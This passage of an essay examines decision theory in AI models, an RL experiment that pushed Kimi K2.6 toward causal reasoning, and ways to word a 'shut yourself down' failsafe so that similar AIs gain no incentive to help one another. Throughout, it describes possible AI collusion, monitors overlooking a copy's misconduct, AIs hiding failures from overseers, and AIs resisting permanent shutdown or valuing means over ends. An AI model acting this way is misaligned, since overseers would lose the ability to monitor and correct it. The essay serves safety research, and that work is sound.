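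DTBench is not very useful for measuring this. Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT's answer on 15 questions, and one of the benchmark's creators judged that FDT and ordinary EDT give different answers on only two of those. They would like to add questions about updateless choice but have not made it a priority.

### Training Kimi against copies of itself

The research note is mainly about an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and one of the six that cooperated fully with very similar players in the similarity experiments. The researchers used reinforcement learning (the "RL" in the note's title), in which a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely.

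They wrote 32 versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma. In one, two market stalls each decide whether to hold their usual price or slash it. In another, two copies of Kimi each write a haiku, and the scoring depends only on which haiku mention a river. Each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the cooperator loses 1 point and the defector gains 2, or 10 in some versions. The prompts did not contain words such as "prisoner," "cooperate" or "decision theory," but Kimi reliably recognized the problem. At each of 70 training steps, Kimi gave 16 answers to every prompt.

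In a sample answer from the first training step, Kimi recognized that slashing the price was the dominant choice, wavered, and decided to hold it because its copy would do whatever it did. It reached the same conclusion halfway through. At the last step, it still recognized that the other vendor was a copy, but reasoned that both copies would see that slashing was dominant. Claude Haiku and GPT 5.4 mini had argued the same way in the similarity experiments.

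The researchers then asked Kimi an open question about which decision theory is correct. In 1,000 samples, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as it had before training, although the training had not rewarded any philosophical view. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT's side to CDT's and 2 moved the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had originally agreed with EDT alone.

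Only three of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Of the other 21, seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, three were stag hunts and three were abstract. Kimi had therefore learned something more general than how to play the game it was trained on. Its score on the capability questions remained just under 90%, so it still understood the subject.

### Why copies learn to defect

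Rewarding a model for its points can teach it to defect against itself, even though copies that both cooperate score more than copies that both defect, because the training compares answers within a group. The researchers gave each of Kimi's answers the average score it would get against the others in its group. They then made an answer more likely if it beat the group's average and less likely if it fell short.

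Suppose a developer trains A this way on the two-AI example, using groups of four answers, and in one group three answers are "help" and one is "don't help." Each "help" answer is matched with two other "help" answers and one "don't help," so it scores 0.4 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.6. The "don't help" answer is matched with three "help" answers and scores 0.8. The group average is 0.65, so training makes helping less likely.

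| Answers that help | Helper's score | Non-helper's score | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.70 | none | 0.70 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0 of 4 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In every mixed group, non-helpers score 0.2 more than helpers. Half of that gap is what a helper gives up by helping. The other half arises because no answer plays against itself, so in a group this small a non-helper faces more helpers than a helper does. In a very large group, the gap shrinks to 0.1, which is exactly A's gain from not helping under CDT. Training therefore moves A down the table, even though each row has a lower average score than the one above it.

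All four answers come from the same model, which has the same probability of helping each time. Given that probability, one answer is no evidence about another. The probability links the copies' choices, but the training holds it constant when comparing acts, so helping gets no credit for being evidence that the other copy helps.

Subtracting the group's average does not cause this. The researchers explain in the discussion below the note that rewarding each answer by its raw score would push the model the same way on average, but with more noise.

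The result would be different if the developer took two versions of the model, let each play only against its own copies and kept the version with the higher score. The version that always helps would get 0.7 and the one that never helps would get 0.5, so the developer would keep the one that always helps. Some commenters pointed out that evolutionary methods, which select among whole models, could favor cooperation for this reason.

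### Earlier theory

The experiment fits a mathematical result from Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021). *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* studies settings in which rewards depend both on what an agent does and on its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each act. One example is a self-driving car. Careful driving prevents accidents on a given day, but if other drivers learn that cars of this type are always careful, they will start cutting them off.

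Bell and colleagues studied agents that learn to estimate how much reward each act brings, and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. They proved that if such an agent keeps trying every act and settles on a policy, the policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that each act the agent takes is the best one available, given that its policy stays as it is.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes one box gets 10 and an agent that always takes both gets 5. But whatever the agent's policy, taking both boxes on a particular occasion brings 5 more than taking one. So the only ratifiable policy is to take both, and the agent can't settle on the policy with the highest payoff.

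They also show that when an agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium when both players follow them. In the two-AI example, the only such policy is never to help, so an agent of this kind could play its own copy indefinitely and never settle on helping.

The proof has limits. If the agent stops exploring, it can get stuck on any policy that always picks the same act, including helping. Bell and colleagues also did not analyze the kind of training used on Kimi, which adjusts the model's probabilities directly instead of estimating each act's value. They cite earlier work showing that learners that assign values to whole policies usually end up with the policy EDT favors. So reinforcement learning doesn't have to favor CDT, but the common methods seem to when a model trains against copies of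 itself.

How the reward is calculated can also matter. Oesterheld (2019) points out that an agent trained to please an overseer is guided by both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to judge its acts. Suppose the overseer follows EDT, thinks that A and B are exact copies, and scores A's choice before learning what B did. The overseer will give A 0.7 for helping and 0.5 for not helping, so A will learn to help even if it wants only a high score and reasons causally about how to get it.

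### Causal reasoning as a safeguard

The most capable models lean away from CDT, so for now a developer who wants a causal reasoner can't count on ordinary training to produce one. Anthropic does mention an argument by Alex Mallen that models that seek reward will probably behave according to CDT. One of DTBench's creators takes the current leaning as a sign that companies are not yet doing much training in which copies compete for individual rewards. If so, the leaning could weaken or reverse as they do more of it.

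Deliberately training a model toward CDT looks more promising, but the evidence is thin. The researchers designed the Kimi experiment to make the effect easy to observe, and they don't know how large it would be in more realistic training. Even after 70 training steps aimed at defection, Kimi kept about two-thirds of its answers that agreed with EDT alone. The researchers also say developers might easily override any shift toward CDT by training for the attitudes they want, but they have no good estimate of how best to counter such a shift. If attitudes are that easy to change, developers could presumably train toward CDT in the same way, although later training for something else might undo it.

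It would also be hard to tell whether the training had worked. One commenter, who prefers FDT, thought that FDT would probably recommend defecting in Kimi's training because of how the answers were scored. If so, an AI could defect throughout training without having become a causal reasoner. It would have learned that cooperating doesn't increase its reward when its answers compete with its copies' answers, and it might still help when nobody was scoring it. A convincing test would need to include cases where FDT and CDT clearly recommend different actions.

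Even an AI that really follows causal decision theory (CDT) might not keep following it, since it might rewrite itself to cooperate with its later copies. And if capable models reject CDT because they reason better, an AI trained to accept CDT could reason its way to rejecting it just when the failsafe depends on that training. This last worry is speculative, but it matters because the failsafe is meant for AIs whose abilities their makers have underestimated.

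### What would be lost

Two causal reasoners in the two-AI example each have a 0.5 chance of shutdown when they could have had 0.7. The designers of a failsafe may not mind that, but similar problems come up in ordinary work. In one of Kimi's training prompts, two satellites share a radio link. All their data arrives if both send at a fair rate, but none does if both flood the channel. A company that runs many copies of one model doesn't want them to reason their way into flooding it. The researchers think "multiagent turf wars" may be more likely between agents that follow CDT and could destabilize a company's internal security. They also think CDT doesn't account for mechanisms that may be crucial for avoiding the worst futures and reaching the best ones.

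But developers would want to prevent some kinds of cooperation. Anthropic notes that models inclined toward EDT might cooperate without interacting directly, which could make it harder to use them to monitor each other. For example, a monitor might overlook a copy's misconduct because it expected copies in its position to do the same for it. The Kimi researchers add that following CDT might make some ways of taking over harder for AIs plotting against their makers. On the other hand, Anthropic notes that other agents might find it easier to cooperate with a model that leans toward EDT.

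The balance probably depends on what the AI is for. If it works alone, a developer would lose little by making it a causal reasoner, and would gain some protection against it helping or colluding with other AIs like it. If it works in a large team of copies, a developer who made them causal reasoners would need another way to get them to cooperate.

The obvious way is to reward the whole team. If A's reward in the two-AI example is the sum of both AIs' chances of shutdown, helping adds 0.2 to it whatever B does, so even a causal reasoner will learn to help. Commenters on the Kimi experiment thought that AI companies probably already train teams of agents on shared rewards. Shared rewards would restore the useful cooperation, but they could also defeat the purpose of the safeguard. An AI that learned from them to value other AIs' success would have a motive to help them shut down, whatever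 its decision theory. Or, as one commenter expected, the AI might learn to favor decision theories on which copies cooperate.

### Endorsing a theory and acting on it

A developer who trained an AI to reason causally would probably check the result by asking it questions, but the answers can depend heavily on how the questions are phrased. Before its training, Kimi never said that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational, and afterward it said so 18 times out of 20. Yet when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same dilemma, Kimi said no all 20 times, both before and after training. In its written reasoning, Kimi persuaded itself to agree with most of LessWrong that cooperation is rational. In another informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem when asked in the usual way, but only one when told to ignore what most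 philosophers think.

Models may also be giving the answer they think the questioner wants. In one of Anthropic's transcripts, Mythos 5 considered a version of the termite letter, in which an agent must decide whether to pay $100 million after receiving a letter about a possible scandal. It worked through the theories and sided with FDT and CDT against paying. But it also identified the problem's source, a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, recalled that they argue for refusing, and wrote, "The expected answer: No." We can't tell how much its choice came from the reasoning rather than from knowing the published answer.

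One commenter suspects that this also explains why models name FDT so often, since people who bring up such an obscure theory usually like it. That could well affect many conversations, but the question that Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered 100 times only asked which decision theory the model thought was correct, without mentioning FDT. Their answers might still have been influenced by a general guess about what sort of person asks such questions.

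A model might not act on its opinion about decision theory, even if that opinion is sincere and stable. In the similarity experiments, several models cooperated more as a similarity score rose, even though the score came from coin tosses and no decision theory recommends responding to it. A model could endorse CDT in discussion and still respond to such a score, or favor FDT and still defect out of a habit learned in training.

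The Kimi experiment is some evidence that a model's opinions and choices are connected, because training that rewarded only choices also changed its opinions. A developer who trained opinions in order to change choices would be relying on the reverse effect, which the experiment did not test. It would be safer to train and test the choices themselves, in situations where the AI believes it has something to gain or lose. That is difficult with an AI that wants to be shut down, because if it already has a working off switch, it makes the decision that matters only once, just before it turns itself off.

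## Whether the shutdown goal can be worded to remove the incentive

Developers could change what an AI wants instead of how it decides. A self-interested AI has a reason to help similar AIs only because their help would bring it closer to its own goal. If a shutdown that depended on help didn't count toward that goal, the AI would gain nothing from evidence that others would help it. Conitzer suggests a goal of this kind, "to shut yourself down without outside help from other AIs," and thinks it "might suffice," but he doesn't test the wording on an example. The calculations below apply it, and several other changes to the goal, to the two-AI example. These calculations are illustrations and don't come from the works that proposed the changes.

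### Two readings of "without outside help"

Conitzer's wording is ambiguous. On a counterfactual reading, A's shutdown counts if it would have happened even without other AIs' help. On a strict reading, it counts only if no other AI actually helped.

On the counterfactual reading, B's choice doesn't affect A's chance of a shutdown that counts. That chance is 0.5 if A doesn't help and 0.4 if it does, however alike the two AIs are, so CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend not helping. This reading removes the incentive to help even for an updateless AI that can already shut itself down. In the able-or-unable example, a rescue by the other AI no longer counts, so the policy "help if able" is worth 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49 to each AI beforehand, and "never help" is worth 0.5.

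On the strict reading, A succeeds only if B does not help. Not helping is worth 0.5 × (1 − h0) to A, and helping is worth 0.4 × (1 − h1). Helping can therefore be worth more only if Δ is negative, meaning that B is less likely to help if A helps than if A doesn't. For instance, if h1 were 0.2 and h0 were 0.5, helping would be worth 0.32 and not helping 0.25.

In the table below, the first figure in each pair is what A can expect if it helps, and the second is what it can expect if it doesn't.

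| Strength of the link | Original goal | Counterfactual reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 1 (h1 = 1, h0 = 0) | 0.70 / 0.50 | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0 / 0.50 |
| Δ = 0.5 (h1 = 0.75, h0 = 0.25) | 0.625 / 0.575 | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.10 / 0.375 |
| Δ = 0 (h1 = h0 = 0.5) | 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.20 / 0.25 |

So both readings remove the incentive to help, at least for AIs that understand the wording as their developers intended.

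### Unwanted help

The strict reading gives A a new incentive to stop other AIs from helping it. If A thinks B has a 0.5 chance of helping, preventing that help would raise A's chance of success from 0.25 to 0.5. A might therefore disable or mislead B, even though A's makers want it only to press the switch. Another AI could also pressure A by threatening to help it.

A more serious problem is that help could disable the failsafe. On the strict reading, A can no longer achieve its primary goal once B has helped, so it turns to its secondary goal. Like Russell's coffee machine, it then has a reason to stay on. Anyone who wanted to keep A running could do so just by having another AI help it in some small way.

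The counterfactual reading has a milder version of this problem. Suppose B opens a barrier that A could never have opened alone. A can now reach the switch, but pressing it would not count, because A could not have got there without help. If A has a secondary goal, it will probably pursue that goal instead of pressing the switch, with one fewer barrier around it. In the two-AI example, B's help has a 0.3 chance of putting A in this position.

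Developers could deal with this by giving an assisted shutdown partial credit. Say an unassisted shutdown is worth 1 to A, an assisted one is worth 0.2, and its secondary task is worth less than that. If B opens A's barrier, A will still press the switch. But B's help adds only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to A's expected value, which is less than the 0.1 that A gives up by helping, so A won't help even an exact copy. Any credit below 1/3 has this effect. If one act can help many AIs, the credit has to be smaller. For example, it has to be below 1/4 if ten others could each add 0.04 to A's chance of being shut down. This seems better than either reading of Conitzer's wording, though it makes the goal more complicated.

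### Help that still counts

The calculation for partial credit also shows how large a loophole can be before the counterfactual reading fails. If a loophole lets A count a share s of B's help toward its own goal, A should help if 0.3 × s × Δ is greater than 0.1. When s is below 1/3, no link between A's and B's choices is strong enough to make helping worthwhile. The wording can therefore have small loopholes and still work for two AIs, but some of its loopholes could let A count all of B's help.

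The largest gap in the wording is that it may not exclude help from copies. If A regards B as another instance of itself, it may not consider B's help to be "outside help from other AIs". All of the help then counts, and A again gains 0.2 by helping an exact copy. Copies' decisions are also likely to be the most closely linked to A's, so the wording might fail where the incentive is strongest.

This can happen even if A has an ordinary view of personal identity. A developer may run one model as thousands of instances, retrain it every few weeks, and allow it to start subprograms that work on its behalf. It isn't obvious which of these "yourself" covers. The developer could specify one process on one machine and treat everything else as outside. A subprogram that A started on another server would then count as outside help. That might be an advantage, because Conitzer doesn't want the AI to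 create more AI systems before it shuts down.

B can also help A through people, whom Conitzer's wording doesn't mention. B might persuade an engineer to weaken A's barrier, or publish a way around it that someone then tries on A. A developer can't just exclude all human help, because in Goldstein and Robinson's scheme, and in one of Conitzer's versions, people shut the AI down in return for its work. If that shutdown didn't count, the AI would have no reason to do the work. So the goal would have to exclude help from people prompted by an AI but allow help from people acting for their own reasons. It is difficult to tell the two apart if those people regularly take advice from AI systems.

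The counterfactual reading also requires A to judge what would have happened without help. The forum post *Counterfactual control incentives* discusses a similar case, in which an AI could increase a player's purchases by changing how the player ranks the items. To remove this incentive, the AI's target is changed to what the player would have bought under the original rankings, "everything else being equal." The post stresses that this target has no clear meaning until someone specifies what else stays the same.

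For A, it could be hard to specify what counts as being shut down without help. If B hadn't helped, A might have tried harder, or its makers might have been less alert. B might also publish a way past a barrier that A would have found by itself a week later. A would then need B's help to be shut down today, but not to be shut down this month. Or B might teach A to break codes, and A might use this skill a year later to open its own barrier. People could reasonably disagree about whether A did that without help. If A wrongly counts less than a third of the benefit of B's help as its own achievement, it still has no reason to help a single copy. With many AIs, the margin for error is smaller.

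Finally, the wording applies only to the primary goal. If A and B both fail to shut themselves down, they turn to their tasks, and each may be able to help with the other's. Suppose each has a 0.5 chance of completing its task alone, and helping has the same effects on their chances as before. They then face the same prisoner's dilemma, with finished tasks in place of shutdowns, and under EDT A should help if Δ is above 1/3. Such help could be harmless or even useful, but AIs might also help one another by hiding failures from their overseers or by obtaining more computing power. A developer could add "without outside help from other AIs" to the secondary goal too, but the AI would then be of little use in a team.

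### Making delay costly

Conitzer wants the AI to shut down "gracefully and quickly," and a developer can try to make speed part of the goal. Martin, Everitt and Hutter's negative rewards would do this, because the AI would lose reward at every step before shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls such an agent fairly safe but not very useful, which is the problem Conitzer's barriers are meant to solve.

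If helping B delays A's own shutdown, a penalty for delay makes helping less attractive. B's help is worth at most 0.3 to A, so A won't help even an exact copy if it loses more than 0.3 in total by doing so. A already gives up 0.1 by helping, so the penalty must be more than 0.2 to stop it from helping an exact copy. The same limit of 0.3 applies in the able-or-unable example, where an able AI gives up 0.02 by helping. A penalty of more than 0.28 therefore makes "never help" the better policy, even for an updateless AI.

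But a penalty for every minute the AI stays on would also increase the value of being helped. Suppose A cares only about how soon it shuts down. Helping B delays A's shutdown by one minute and brings B's forward by an hour on average, and B can do the same for A. Under EDT, A should help if Δ is above 1/60, a much lower threshold than before. Making the penalty per minute ten times larger wouldn't change this threshold, because it would multiply both the loss from helping and the gain from being helped by ten.

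To avoid this, the developer could penalize only delays that occur once the switch is within the AI's reach. An AI still behind its barrier would then have no extra reason to want help. But it could escape the penalty by stopping one step short of the switch, helping the others, and then taking the last step. And a fast AI may need only a moment to help, perhaps by sending a single message, so even a brief delay would have to carry a very large penalty.

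A steep penalty could also lead the AI to choose a quick but destructive way of shutting down over a slower, safer one. It could make the AI neglect its task while it searches for ways to shut down, which Conitzer lists as a separate concern. He thinks developers can arrange things so that an AI's best option, after a short search, is to stop searching and work for a good while. A penalty that grows every minute would make this harder.

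### Leaving little for help to add

If A will almost certainly shut down anyway, other AIs can do little for it. Suppose B's help prevents 60% of the failures A would otherwise have, and helping B still lowers A's chance of shutting down by 0.1. If A's unaided chance is 0.9 and B is an exact copy, A's chance is 0.92 if it helps and 0.9 if it doesn't. If its unaided chance is 0.95, A's chance is 0.94 if it helps and 0.95 if it doesn't. So A has no incentive to help when its unaided chance is above about 0.93.

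But the failsafe needs shutdown to be hard for weak AIs. Conitzer's design has two sandboxes, one inside the other. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying capability can break out and reach the switch, but it must still hold less capable AIs. He also recommends puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves, so that people don't come to depend on an AI that escapes years later. With such puzzles, most AIs' chance of escape would be close to 0 or 1. The AIs with almost no chance would have the most to gain from help.

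A promise of shutdown could raise a weak AI's chance of being shut down without weakening the barrier. If its makers reliably shut it down once it has done its work, it can be nearly certain of shutdown even though it can't break out, and help from other AIs adds little. But the promise is less effective if the AI's goal penalizes delay. If the AI has to work for a year first, and each day of waiting counts against its goal, another AI that can get it out today offers something valuable. A developer who relies on the promise should therefore make the AI indifferent to how long it waits.

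It also matters whether the goal is permanent or temporary shutdown. If an AI only wants to be shut down once, the prospect of a restart gives it no reason to help other AIs. But Goldstein and Robinson point out that an AI seeking temporary shutdown might first set up defenses to stop people from permanently disabling it while it is off, especially if it has a secondary goal to pursue after restarting. That seems worse than the risk that it would help other AIs.

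### Penalizing effects on the world

A broader change would make the AI avoid having much effect on anything. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) propose this as an alternative to specifying every safety requirement separately. They try to define low impact so that many otherwise unsafe goals become safe, even for a very powerful AI. For example, an action has a low impact if any difference it makes is soon lost in a chaotic, unpredictable process. Conitzer sees such work as complementary to his own, since it could help ensure that an AI that reaches the switch does nothing except press it.

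In the two-AI example, an impact penalty works like a penalty for delay. If A counts the effects of helping B as a loss of more than 0.2, on top of the 0.1 it already gives up, no link is strong enough to make helping worthwhile. Unlike a penalty for every minute, an impact penalty doesn't increase A's desire for help. It also discourages many other unwanted acts, such as creating new AIs to make sure the shutdown has worked.

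The penalty must not apply to everything the AI does. The developer has to exempt A's own shutdown, which may have large effects if people depend on A, and also has to leave A able to do useful work. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest allowing particular large effects through targeted loopholes, which is possible because people can often describe the benefit they want more clearly than the harms they fear. But if A's permitted work included maintaining other AI systems, A might be able to help them through the same loophole.

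A further problem arises when many AIs decide alike. Another forum post, *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, makes a similar point about "oracles," AIs that only answer questions. Restricting an oracle to very short answers limits what it can do alone, but many such oracles could each contribute a small part of something larger. Similarly, A and ten similar AIs could each contribute a small piece of a method for getting past barriers. If contributing lowers an AI's own chance by 0.01 and raises every other AI's chance by 0.03, then A gains 0.3 when all the others contribute. Under EDT, a link of 1/30 with each of them is enough. If the impact penalty doesn't count effects this small, it won't stop the AIs from contributing. To prevent this, A would have to count what similar AIs do along with it as part of its own impact.

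### Subtracting what others would have done anyway

Stuart Armstrong addresses cooperation between similar agents more directly in *Acausal trade barriers*. Such cooperation is called acausal trade when the agents cannot affect one another. Armstrong imagines Clippy, who values only paperclips, and Stapley, who values only staples. Clippy can make either one paperclip or ten staples, and Stapley can make either one staple or ten paperclips. They are otherwise identical, so each expects the other to choose as it does, and each makes ten items for the other.

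To prevent this, Armstrong changes what the agents value so that both defect. Clippy's on switch now has a tiny chance of failing, and its new goal is the number of paperclips minus the number expected if it had never been switched on. When both agents cooperate, there are ten paperclips, but Stapley can't tell whether Clippy is running, so it would have made those ten anyway and Clippy scores about 0. When both defect, Clippy makes one paperclip that would not otherwise exist, so it scores 1.

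This method fails when applied directly to the shutdown goal. Paperclips can exist without Clippy, but nobody can help A shut down if A was never switched on. We could count an AI that was never on as having achieved its goal or as having failed, but either way the number to subtract is the same whatever B does. If that number is 1, A's score with an exact copy is −0.3 if A helps and −0.5 if it doesn't, so A still gains 0.2 by helping.

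The method can work if we choose a different event. Suppose A always runs, but there is a tiny chance that a fault prevents it from helping anyone, and B can't detect the fault. A's score is its chance of shutdown minus the chance it would have had with the fault. If both AIs help, A's chance is 0.7. With the fault, it would have been 0.8, because A would have kept the 0.1 it gives up by helping and still received B's help. Its score is therefore −0.1. If neither helps, A's chance is 0.5 with or without the fault, so its score is 0. A weaker link doesn't change these scores, because B's help is included in both chances.

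A would then choose like a causal reasoner, whatever decision theory it followed, so the developer wouldn't have to train it to accept CDT. One commenter on Armstrong's post asked how his modified agents would differ from agents that follow CDT, and in this example they don't. Armstrong also thinks events are much easier to define than identity. This gives his approach an advantage over Conitzer's wording, because a fault in one particular machine is easier to specify than the difference between A and "other AIs."

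Commenters also pointed out that the method depends on other agents being unable to check whether the event occurred. If B could detect the fault and would refuse to help a faulty A, A's score for helping would be 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the incentive would return. Some worried that an agent rewarded only for its own contribution might replace other agents with subagents it controlled, so that the subagents' output would count as its own. An AI that took over other systems for this reason would be more dangerous than one that helped them shut down.

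### Having no preference about when to shut down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a different kind of goal, in which the AI neither seeks nor resists shutdown. It has preferences only between possible lives of the same length. It might prefer a two-day life in which it makes ten paperclips to one in which it makes five, but it has no preference between either of these and any three-day life.

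Thorstad describes agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained in 2026 to behave roughly this way. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could step on a button that delayed the end of the game. Training rewarded them for collecting as many coins as they could in the time they had, and for varying how long their games lasted. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both.

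Thorstad objects that this makes the agents less useful. In his example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and the agent can collect more coins in the longer game. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a neutral one does so only about half the time, no matter how many coins the extra steps would bring. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax-dodger. Like the student who saw no point in studying, the tax-dodger reasons that he will wish he hadn't paid his taxes whether or not he ends up in jail. Thorstad accepts that safety can justify some loss of usefulness, but doubts that the shutdown problem is serious enough to justify this one.

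An AI with these preferences would gain nothing by being helped to shut down, so it would have no reason to help others in the hope of getting such help. But Thornley's proposal also removes the shutdown goal itself, because it rules out preferring a short life to a long one. If the AI turned out to be more capable than its makers realized, it would not shut itself down, so someone would have to notice the danger and do it. The AI could also still have a reason to cooperate with similar AIs on its remaining goals. For example, two paperclip makers whose lives will last equally long could each give up one paperclip to make three for the other, and under EDT each should do so if the link is above 1/3.

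Goldstein and Robinson discuss an earlier proposal of this kind by Soares and colleagues. Designers would balance an AI's ordinary goal against a shutdown goal so precisely that the AI is indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson accept that such an AI has no reason to manipulate people into shutting it down, but they think a simple shutdown goal would be much easier to train. If a developer wants an AI that switches itself off, neither proposal is really a way to reword its goal.

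### Written goals and learned goals

Developers can choose the words of a goal, but an AI's actual goals also depend on its training. Conitzer gives the example of an AI trained to "always complete all objectives given." If its developers tell it to shut down quickly and give it a secondary goal in case it fails to do so, it may put off shutting down until it has achieved the secondary goal. He also warns that an AI might appear in every test to have learned the right goal and still pursue a different one elsewhere.

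The words "without outside help from other AIs" are especially easy to lose in training. If A never receives help while it is learning, it would get the same rewards whether its goal was to shut down or to shut down without help, so training would not favor the second goal. The developer would have to include cases in which other AIs help A, and give it little or no reward for the shutdowns that result.

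This could be practical in a simulated environment on the counterfactual reading. The developer could rerun each case with the help removed and give the full reward only if A still shut down. That would avoid much of the argument about what would have happened without the help, at least during training. The developer would also have to include cases involving copies, people and indirect help, or the AI might learn a version of the rule that doesn't cover them.

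Even a much simpler rule than Conitzer's, with no condition about why the shutdown happened, can be hard to teach. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that no amount of success at an AI's task should outweigh an instruction to shut down. They call the underlying idea simple, since a person who says "shut down" prefers the AI to shut down, but find that it is hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

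A different problem arises when training rewards progress toward a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies what happens when an AI learns to value a step toward a goal for its own sake. In the paper's example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Common methods of learning from people's choices don't distinguish these cases, so an AI may conclude that Alice enjoys vegetables when she dislikes them.

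Their main example has three states. The agent starts in an ordinary state, which it usually takes a long time to leave. It then passes through an intermediate state, which has a reward of −1, and reaches the goal, which has a large reward, before returning to the ordinary state. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and the agent takes 100 steps on average to leave the ordinary state. An agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step. If training mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, then by the mistaken rewards always moving on earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state forever earns 5. The agent therefore stays there, although by the correct rewards it loses 1 at every step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means and ends leads to this result if the goal is valuable enough and the agent can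 reach it only rarely.

They also describe a real case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent had to use a ladder to get a key, and its rewards came from a model of people's preferences. It had learned to value the top of the ladder, so it stayed there indefinitely and never finished the level, which would have ended the game and its rewards.

A shutdown goal is vulnerable in the same way, because an AI can collect the reward for shutting down only once. Marklund and colleagues point out that an AI rewarded for steps toward shutdown may stay on and keep taking those steps. For instance, it might open one barrier after another and never press the switch. This example is hypothetical, but never shutting down would be a worse failure than briefly delaying shutdown to help other AIs.

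The same mistake could also give an AI a direct motive to help. If training rewards A for opening barriers, A may come to value open barriers in general, including those around other AIs. If it valued them enough, it would help B regardless of its decision theory. A rule that gives A no credit for receiving help would not affect this motive.

Developers could reduce this risk by rewarding only the shutdown and none of the steps toward it, although an AI usually learns more slowly when rewards are rare. Goldstein and Robinson suggest a similar approach, giving the AI a large reward every time it presses a shutdown button during training. But they acknowledge that the AI might learn to care about the button rather than the shutdown. It would then have a reason to disable the mechanism behind the button, so that it could keep pressing the button without turning off.
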